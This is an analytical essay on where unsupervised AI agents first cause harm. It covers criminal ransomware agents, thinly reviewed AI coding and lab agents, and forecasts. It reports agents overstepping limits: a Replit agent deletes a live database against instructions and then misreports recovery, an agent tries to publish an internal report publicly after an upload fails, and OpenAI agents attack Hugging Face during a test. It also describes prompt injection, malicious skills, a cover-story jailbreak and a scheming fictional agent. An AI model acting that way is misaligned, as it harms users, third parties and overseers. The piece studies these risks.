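Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who went much further, using the same programming agent as the GTG-1002 hackers. The attacker stole data and threatened to publish it, and may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped decide how to enter networks and which data to take. It studied the victims' finances to set ransoms and wrote notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000.

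The attacker gave Claude standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing. In Anthropic's simulated example of a session, the attacker had also disabled the confirmations that normally make the agent stop and ask a person to approve its next action. But Anthropic does not say which decisions the attacker checked and which Claude made alone, and it lists the demands without saying whether anyone paid.

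In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an operation it called JadePuffer as the first documented ransomware attack run entirely by a language model. But ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and found the login details the agent needed. The agent then moved through the victim's network, at one point fixing a failed login in 31 seconds. It wrote the ransom note and encrypted more than 1,300 records, according to Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*.

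But the agent bungled the extortion. It encrypted the data so that the victim could not recover it, even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note appeared to be one that explanatory texts often use as an example, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. Financial Express calls the address functional, but it may still not have belonged to the attacker. If it didn't, the attacker could not have collected the ransom even if the victim had paid. Someone who read the note before the agent left it might have noticed the problem with the address.

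The most detailed record of a criminal's agent comes from an affiliate of The Gentlemen who left a server open to the internet. Researchers at the website Cybernews found the server in July 2026, with 3.1 terabytes of data from more than 30 companies. According to ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla*, the affiliate typically gave the agent the address of a company's system, a username and a password. The agent handled almost everything else, from exploring the network to estimating how much the victim would pay, and could work on several companies at once.

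Google's next report described a faster operation, in which an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents solved technical problems without an operator. Google still said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks against real targets. This fits the other cases if "fully autonomous" means that no person chooses the target or arranges access to it.

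Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a case that came closer to that. It says a Chinese-speaking hacker used an agent that found its own targets and started attacks without human intervention. However, the impact the team confirmed came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an attempt to use the Chinese model DeepSeek to exploit one flaw failed. So the agent with the most freedom in these cases seems to have achieved the least.

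Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a more successful case, in which agents breached a company's network during a ransomware attack. Unit 42 estimated that the same work would normally take human operators around two weeks. The attacker said during negotiations that the agents ran on frontier models. This may be true, but an attacker demanding a ransom has an incentive to exaggerate.

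In most of these cases, a person still chose the victim or provided the initial access, and the agent did most of the work after that. Claude had similar freedom in the research it led at Anthropic, which made up 26% of the total in August 2026. So criminals do not clearly leave more of the task to AI than a frontier lab does, but they do remove the safeguards around the agent and send it into other people's systems.

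The cases may not be typical. Investigators learn most from careless attackers, such as the affiliate with the open server, and may never hear about an agent that fails or steals without being noticed. Most of the investigators also work for companies that sell security or AI, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject.

### When a criminal still wants a person involved

In September 2026 an affiliate of another ransomware gang, 3AM, encrypted 37 machines at a group of British schools. The security company Bitdefender concluded that a person and an AI model had shared the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*. It thinks the person chose the tasks and the model handled the retries. When a command failed, a new version followed within about 40 to 100 seconds, even if it was a complete rewrite, while moving to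 a new task took minutes. The timing makes Bitdefender's explanation plausible, but it is indirect evidence.

Bitdefender also thinks this division of labour makes economic sense for attackers, and the formula may explain why. A person's help is worth the increase in *q* multiplied by *G*. Suppose supervising one attempt takes $100 worth of a skilled criminal's time.

| Attempted crime | Gain if it succeeds (*G*) | Success without a person | Success with a person | Value of the person's help |
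|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fraud | $500 | 0.1% | 0.2% | $0.50 |
| Theft from a small business | $20,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | $20 |
| Extortion of a large company | $200,000 | 2% | 10% | $16,000 |

The criminal supervises only the extortion. Supervision would double the success rate of the other two crimes, but the extra money would be worth less than the time spent supervising. Criminals will probably give agents the most freedom in cheap attacks on many people, and keep a person involved where one mistake could lose a large ransom. As agents improve, supervision will improve the chance of success less, so criminals will have less reason to supervise even the large attacks.

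Liability and the risk of losing customers make a business consider some of the harm its AI does to others. In a ransomware attack, though, the person supervising an AI agent is there only to protect the ransom, and may well let the agent delete a hospital's backups.

### What still holds criminals back

Providers can close a criminal's account, as Anthropic did after the 2025 extortion campaign. Anthropic also began building a detector for similar activity and shared technical traces of the attack with partners. The sooner a ban comes, the more it adds to the cost of each attempt. If a replacement account costs $50, banning each account after 100 attempts adds only $0.50 per attempt. Banning each account after two attempts adds $25, which is enough to make the earlier $20 crime unprofitable.

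Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers now automate the creation of accounts and pool many of them, so each ban disrupts them less. Its clearest examples are groups linked to China, but it says criminals also keep seeking access to commercial models. Safeguards seem to drive some criminals away. Billy Leonard of Google, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google says 2026 will be the year AI supercharges cybercrime*, says safeguards have pushed many towards unrestricted models sold in the criminal underground. This shift protects the provider's reputation, but it helps victims only if the underground models are worse or harder to use.

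Fear of exposure also restrains criminals, and agents can make exposure more likely. JadePuffer's code contained detailed notes on why the agent took each step, and Sysdig expects these notes to help defenders. Cybernews reconstructed the affiliate's whole operation from the logs on the open server. A criminal who leaves an agent unwatched may not know what evidence it is leaving behind. But exposure matters much less to criminals whose own government will not arrest them, as long as they avoid traveling to countries that would.

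Extortionists also need victims to believe them. A company pays because it expects to get its data back or to keep it from being published. Victims would learn from cases like JadePuffer that paying is pointless. If half of those who now pay stopped, *q* would fall by half for every extortionist. An agent that exaggerates what it has stolen, as Claude did for the GTG-1002 hackers, could also ruin a negotiation once the victim asks for proof.

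A gang with a reputation to protect therefore has a reason to check its AI agents' work, but its affiliates benefit from that reputation without always protecting it. ITPro's *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* describes an affiliate of The Gentlemen, known as Azazel, who secretly ran his own extortion site and kept the gang's share. He also deleted the live database of a financial registry after copying it. He used AI agents and may be the person whose server Cybernews found, since the two reports have a lot in common. A gang that can't stop an affiliate from cheating it is unlikely to control how carefully he supervises an agent. Many other crimes, such as using a stolen bank password, don't depend on the victim trusting the criminal.

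The cost of computing hardly restrains criminals at present. The affiliate whose server Cybernews found spent between $0.40 and $4 on AI per company, not counting servers and stolen logins. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* found that one of the gang's victims had paid $190,000, down from a first demand of $250,000. An affiliate's 90% share would be $171,000. At $4 per attempt, one such payment in about 43,000 attempts would cover the cost of the AI. If servers, logins and the affiliate's time raised the full cost to $1,000 per attempt, one payment in 171 attempts would cover it. The $190,000 comes from a single case, and the average ransom could be much smaller, but the AI would still be a minor expense.

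SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used a stolen access token to run powerful AI processors at a victim's expense.

### Models without a provider

Account bans and monitoring work only if a criminal's requests pass through a company that can read them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its weights, and run it on their own computers. The developer then can't monitor its use or withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. A user with some skill can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. The developer's licence may forbid crime, but it is no easier to enforce against an anonymous attacker than the criminal law is.

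The evidence that criminals already run open-weight models out of providers' sight is mixed. Microsoft researchers suspect that JadePuffer ran on a modified open-weight model, according to Financial Express, but Sysdig has not named the model. The Gentlemen's affiliate used DeepSeek, whose developer has published many of its models, but the logs recorded a charge for each piece of text the model processed, which suggests that a company was hosting it. That company could have cut the affiliate off, though he might then have moved to another host or to his own machines. The clearest example of attackers doing this is a suspected espionage operation, in which a group linked to China put open-weight models on cloud systems it had broken into.

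Open-weight models are also weaker than the best commercial ones. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the frontier by about four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so a model four months behind could manage tasks about half as long as the best models can, and one seven months behind could manage tasks about 30% as long. This assumes that open-weight models improve along the same trend. Criminals without good hardware would get less out of them.

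The gap matters most for attacks that only the best models can carry out, such as those that require finding new flaws in well-defended software. It matters much less for the crimes described above, many of which relied on stolen passwords or flaws the victims could have fixed. JadePuffer got in through a known weakness. When a frontier lab adds safeguards to a model with a new hacking skill, it may keep that skill from many criminals for four to seven months, which gives defenders time to repair the flaws the model can find. That delay does little to protect a school that hasn't installed last year's security updates.

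## Does autonomy grow fastest where mistakes are cheap and can be undone?

A ransomware gang can leave an agent unsupervised because most of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people. A programmer may do the same even though the harm falls on her, because it is so small. If an agent breaks a page on her website and she can restore the old version in a minute, checking every edit in advance takes longer than fixing the occasional bad one. By the formula from the first section, it makes sense to drop the check even if liability and the fear of losing customers work perfectly well here. Dropping it becomes dangerous when people underestimate the possible harm or keep working the same way after it has grown.

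### What makes code easy to undo

Most programmers keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which records every saved change and lets them go back to an earlier version. Backups likewise let them restore earlier data. An agent usually works on a separate copy of the code and proposes its changes in a pull request, which the team can inspect before merging it into the shared version. Automated tests compare the code's results with the expected ones and can catch many errors within minutes.

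But restoring old code doesn't recall an email that the new code sent or hide a password that it published. It also helps only after somebody notices the error. Suppose a bug costs a business $10 an hour until someone finds it, and $20 to fix. The total is $30 if a test finds it after an hour, and $7,220 if a customer finds it after 30 days. Suppose also that 1% of an agent's changes contain such a bug, and that a review that would catch it costs $20 per change. The review would then prevent an average loss of $0.30 per change in the first case and about $72 in the second.

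### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed public figures on how much freedom people give agents. It covers sessions in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a task from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service other businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude itself rated the risk and autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10 and judged whether a person was involved.

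Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

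Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but if such actions were spread at random, 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Many are also harmless, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

Claude Code users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
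|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needs no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of the increase in automatic approval may also come from users changing a setting they never liked, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

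The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

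This evidence fits the idea that autonomy grows fastest where mistakes do little harm, but it doesn't test it. Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software, and the tool calls cover other fields at only one point in time, so they can't show how fast autonomy is growing there. Agents may also have spread first among programmers because models are good at code, or because programmers built the agents. Some examples point in the expected direction. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

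People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, which include writing a compiler and finding unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, so people may supervise least closely on tasks where errors are hardest to spot.

The study has large gaps, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. It covers one provider, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking Claude's classifications by hand against customers' data. They also could not link separate tool calls into whole tasks, tell real actions from tests, or see whether a person checked the result later.

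OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures on Codex, the company's competing agent. Weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not software developers. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. By May, according to OpenAI, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. The researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and their figures measure how much work people delegate, not how closely they check it. The growth outside software still matters because a legal memo, unlike code, can't be checked by running a test suite. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take a lot of effort.

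### How much code people still read

The best evidence on review comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

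| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Roughly four in five changes therefore went through without a written comment from a human reviewer. People wrote at least as many comments overall as before, but on a smaller share of a much larger number of changes, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comments. AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers seem to have checked all changes less thoroughly.

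The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few serious errors, in which case *p* was small and the company was right to drop them. But a team reverses a change only after noticing a problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools.

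Open-source code also gets little review. In the sample from *On Autopilot?* (2026), nobody else reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged pull requests that a person wrote with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by 8 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it.

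An extreme case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 agents worked at once and finished in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year. The AI usage would have cost around $165,000 at list prices.

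The change added just over a million lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, and 11 days have only 264. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mainly on other checks. Two other copies of Claude, instructed to look for faults, reviewed each piece of code without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks that worked on both the old and new versions.

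The agents made some strange mistakes. Several ran Git commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, and others replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders. Each time, Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. The new version still introduced 19 known faults, including one caused by a line that ran in the developers' test builds but was missing from the release version. His team has fixed all of them.

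Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in the result. Few projects have such thorough tests or an older version to compare with, but those that do can save a great deal of work by not reading every line.

### When a task only looks reversible

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. He had told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and recovered them.

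The deletion was therefore reversible, and the lasting harm was small. But an experiment with new software should never have put live data at risk, and this one did because the agent could reach the real database from its development environment. Lemkin would also have lost the data if he had believed what the agent told him about recovery. The agent was wrong about its own product, since a description of Replit's restore function quoted in The Stack explicitly includes database changes.

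Customer pressure seems to have worked quickly here. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV. The company began separating test databases from live ones and developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. A few days later, Vanlightly came across a case of Google's Gemini agent deleting the files of a user who was just trying it out.

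A harmless task can also turn dangerous when the agent works around an obstacle. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent inside the company failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt, which someone who approved the original task as routine could not easily have foreseen. If the report had been published, the company could have deleted the page, but not any copies that strangers had made.

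### Small errors that reach many people

A mistake in widely used software can be trivial for each user and still expensive in total. A fault that costs a million users five cents each costs $50,000 in total, as much as the serious error in the first section's example. But nobody sues or changes supplier over five cents. The developer's share of the harm, *k*, may then be close to zero even though the developer is solvent and can be sued.

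Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found traces of it in his own copy and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Sumner says the program started 10% faster on Linux, but hardly anyone otherwise noticed the switch. The case shows that a thinly reviewed change can spread widely, but it doesn't show that the change did any harm.

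Small faults could also accumulate in one company's code until nobody understands it well enough to repair it. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI tools made code more complex and harder to maintain, but also a controlled experiment that found no such effect. Neither their own study nor the Bun case shows minor errors by agents adding up to a serious failure.

### Permissions that widen

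The evidence that permissions widen is much stronger. Claude Code users can tell the agent to stop asking about certain commands. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule, and that the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Users who wrote such a rule to avoid approving harmless calculations may not have realised this. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off, which is harder to do by accident.

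Providers also change what agents may do by default. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Users could still choose another setting. Auto mode ignores the very broad rules described above, so it restricts some people more than before. But users who never changed their settings went from approving each action to approving very few.

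Personal agents take this furthest. OpenClaw, a free AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released under another name in November 2025, became very popular early in 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Users can connect it to their email, calendar, files and command line. Each permission seems reasonable on its own, such as access to email to find a flight confirmation or to the calendar to add the flight, but together they expose the user to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an email could contain instructions to send the user's private files to a stranger.

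Users can also install OpenClaw add-ons called skills. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined on the project's public marketplace. Most people who install OpenClaw at home have no security department to warn them and no insurer asking about their settings. They bear much of the damage themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful, but many can't judge how large it might be. The risk also falls on friends and colleagues whose messages are in the user's inbox, and they never agreed to it.

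### Habits of approval

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic suspects that many do so without reading them. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove this. To test it, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

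Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused only six that it had allowed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. If that result held in real work, *p* would be very small for this kind of review.

The study's finding may not hold, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also designed the study, and it gains when customers let Claude work longer. In Anthropic's own figures, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people can be more selective. Reviewing a plan gives users a real choice about the work, while repeated requests to run commands mostly interrupt it.

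The experiment shows that people become careless within a session, but the evidence that they carry the habit from low-stakes tasks to serious ones is mostly anecdotal. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described one such case on X in February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an AI agent, to ask before acting, but it began deleting emails from her inbox, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. She said she had become overconfident after the agent worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she thought the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation to save space.

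### What people learn from cheap mistakes

Letting agents fail where the damage is small may also make them safer, because developers can study the failures and build safeguards before anyone trusts an agent with a hospital's records. Replit, for example, separated its databases after a deletion that its customer could undo. Sumner's later instructions kept his agents from repeating their early mistakes. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt more often, which may mean that practice teaches people when to step in.

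Auto mode is the best example, because Anthropic measured some of the improvement. The safety organisation Apollo Research attacked it with invented dangerous actions and shared those that got past its check, which Anthropic used to strengthen the check. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

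Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved the actions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Auto mode missed 116 of them, while people missed 910. If auto mode let agents do so much more work that they attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands, as many would get through as with human approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

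Experience with tasks where failures cost little is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If an agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% per task, at 95% confidence. If a failure costs $200, that is at most $0.60 of expected harm per run, which is negligible. If a failure on the next task would cost $5 million, the same record is consistent with up to $15,000 of expected harm per run, even if that task is no harder than the earlier ones.

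## Would dangerous autonomy appear first in these settings?

"First" could mean that a setting's agents are the first able to do serious harm, the first that people allow to act without review, or the first that actually do serious harm. Frontier labs, armed forces, criminals and people who give agents low-value tasks rank differently on each. So whether dangerous autonomy would appear first where markets do not restrain it can depend on which meaning is used.

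### Three meanings of "first"

Frontier labs get new capabilities first almost by definition, because a new model runs on its developer's computers before anyone else can use it. Their lead can be short. Fortune reports that OpenAI was still restricting Astra inside the company in August 2026 but was rolling it out by early September, even though it was the first model OpenAI had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Armed forces and criminals who use commercial models get new capabilities at roughly the same time as other customers, while criminals who run open-weight models wait some months longer.

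Armed forces allow the most autonomy if we count all machines, because older defensive weapons such as the Phalanx gun can fire without human approval. Among general-purpose agents, those doing cheap coding tasks seem to have the most freedom, since many programmers turn off all permission checks. Criminals also remove these checks, but in most known cases a person still chose the victim or provided the initial access. Labs give their research agents wide access, but at least one, Anthropic, automatically monitors what its agents do.

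The order changes again for harm. If any machine counts, armed forces still come first, because of the Patriot accidents of 2003. Among general-purpose agents, criminals come first, because the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 came about a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But a person directed that campaign and intended the harm. If only unintended harm by general-purpose agents counts, labs come first on the public record, though the damage so far has been small.

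Dangerous autonomy means unreviewed action by a system capable of serious harm to people outside the organisation running it, whether or not harm follows. It requires both capability and permission. The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a general-purpose agent having both. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, called it "the highest level of autonomy that we've seen" from a language model in cyber operations, according to WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). Willison more cautiously calls it the "first widely-reported" autonomous cyberattack on another company. An army or a gang may have done something similar without anyone reporting it.

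Nobody at OpenAI approved the attack, so it counts as unreviewed action, though some experts think the word "rogue" overstates the agents' independence. The social scientist Hannes Cools told WVPE that switching off safeguards is "a human decision", and the security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok. Both have a point about OpenAI's responsibility. Cools's objection also supports the argument about settings, because people switched off the safeguards where no customer would notice.

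### The argument in four premises

The claim depends on four premises:

1. Liability, insurance and customers delay autonomy where they apply.
2. They apply only weakly in the four settings.
3. Nothing else restrains autonomy as much in those settings.
4. Systems capable of serious harm are present there.

If all four claims hold, dangerous autonomy should appear in these settings before ordinary commerce. The claims do not imply any order among the four settings. The table compares the settings with an ordinary business.

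| Setting | Capability | Permission | Incentive to drop review | Remaining restraint | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside labs | The best models, weeks or months before release | Wide access, mostly under automated monitoring | Faster research and a lead over rivals | Self-interest, monitors and staff | Small so far, but potentially very large |
| States and armed forces | Commercial models and purpose-built weapons | Full for some narrow defences, partial for most attacks | Jamming, speed and too few operators | Military rules and fear of hitting their own side | Deaths |
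| Crime | Commercial models, or open-weight models some months behind | Whatever the criminal chooses | Failed attempts cost little | Account bans, unreliable agents and the need to collect a ransom | Theft, extortion and lost data, all intended |
| Cheap, reversible tasks | Released models | Often no approval at all | Review costs more than the errors | Backups, tests and automated checks | Usually tiny, unless the task only looks reversible |
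| Ordinary business | Released models | Varies, with less human review of code | Wages and time | Liability, insurers and customers | From a wrong refund to a fatal accident |

The second premise holds best for criminals and armed forces. It is only partly true of labs, because outsiders can sue them and they would lose customers after a bad enough accident. It fits low-stakes tasks poorly, because people stop reviewing those even when they bear all of the harm themselves. Such tasks lead to dangerous autonomy only when someone misjudges the stakes.

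The third premise is false if taken literally, because something restrains autonomy in every setting. But most of these restraints, such as a gang's checks on a ransom note or a lab's checks on an experiment, protect whoever runs the agent. They protect outsiders only when outsiders' interests happen to match the operator's.

METR tested whether labs would notice agents acting without permission, which is one restraint that could protect outsiders. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the labs' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have avoided detection indefinitely, according to the Meetup page for a talk by METR's Thomas Broadley. Agents could still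 do harm before being detected. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after the attack had ended.

OpenAI's controls also did not stop the attack while it was under way. Most of the agents, including those coordinating the others, stopped at once early on 12 July, and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI kept one important safeguard, perhaps by luck. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not copy their own weights out of the company, and that the models continued to run on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing, which it could not have done to an agent that had moved itself to someone else's servers.

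The fourth premise is strongest for labs. Armed forces need a supplier but have had little trouble finding one, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Criminals can also obtain capable models, but they risk losing their accounts or have to settle for weaker models. Forecasters disagree most about the first premise, that liability, insurance and customers delay autonomy at all.

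### What forecasters expected

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, dangerous autonomy appears inside an AI lab. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses its strongest models to speed up its own research. One of them, Agent-4, secretly works against the company while doing that research, before any customer can use it.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written later in 2025 by several of the scenario's authors, explains the reasoning behind the scenario. It argues that the most aggressive users of AI, not the most cautious, will determine how fast it spreads. The three groups that matter most in the scenario are the labs, the government and the military. Labs are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so nothing in particular stops them from using their newest models for their own research.

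This forecast reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that liability is weak. A lab that could gain a decisive lead in AI might remove human review even if it had to pay for every accident, so making labs pay for more of the harm they cause might not delay them much. The forecast's list of key groups leaves out criminals and cheap tasks, so it supports only half of the claim.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that businesses would keep people in control of AI. They expected market forces to be the main reason, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber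 had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results.

But they allow so many exceptions that they contradict the claim less than they first seem to. They exclude military AI and deal with criminal misuse separately. They also accept that companies often race to the bottom on safety when other people suffer the harm, as American mines, steamboats and meatpackers did before regulation. They mention the danger of a company so large that it does catastrophic damage before it goes out of business, and of an obscure one whose agent escapes and copies itself. Their confidence in markets applies mainly to ordinary businesses, where the claim also expects liability, insurance and customers to restrain autonomy most.

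The real conflict is about labs. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development." The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this, since OpenAI had no plans to release the model behind most of it. They could reply that running an agent inside a lab is a kind of deployment, but that would make development and deployment much harder to separate. The attack also supports their view that defence should rest mainly with potential victims, since Hugging Face caught and contained the agents before anyone knew whose they were.

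In May 2026, two months before the attack, the same authors moved closer to expecting dangerous autonomy to appear among criminals and state hackers before businesses. They wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker need not go through "the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital has to train its staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators before it relies on an agent, while someone attacking it can start using one right away. The authors think the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, and they worry about poorly defended schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

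AI Futures Project doubts that even hospitals adopt AI so slowly. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their institutions' approval. Asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting an agent prescribe drugs, because the doctor still makes the decision. But the example shows that employees can adopt AI before their employer, its insurer or its lawyers have considered the risk.

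The events of July 2026 resemble *AI 2027* more in where they happened than in why. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. The agents were trying to do well on a test, whereas Agent-4 in *AI 2027* was trying to escape its makers' control. The attack also began in a safety evaluation rather than in automated research. A lab could prevent much of this by securing its tests, without slowing its research.

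### How much delay can the brakes buy?

Commercial demand can push a business to remove human review as strongly as liability discourages it. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant for doctors. A medical practice could use it to give each doctor more time with patients, or to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. The second option would save four salaries, though the practice still faces lawsuits, insurers and patients who can leave.

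Under the formula from the first section, a deployer drops review once *p*, the chance of an error that review would catch, falls below *s*/(*k·H*). Suppose that *p* halves every six months as agents improve, that a lab bears a tenth of the harm its agents do (*k* = 0.1) and an ordinary business eight tenths (*k* = 0.8), and that both save $100 per run by dropping review. If an error does the same harm in both places, the business drops review 18 months after the lab, because *p* must halve three times to reach one eighth of the level at which the lab dropped it.

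If the business saved $400 per run and the lab still saved $100, the delay would shrink to six months. At $800 it would disappear. In general, if *p* halves every *T* months, the business drops review later than the lab by

*T* · log₂[(*k*₁·*s*₂)/(*k*₂·*s*₁)],

where *k*₁ and *s*₁ belong to the business and *k*₂ and *s*₂ to the lab. A negative result means that the business goes first. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that weak brakes alone do not settle the order. A business under eight times as much market pressure can still go first if it saves more than eight times as much.

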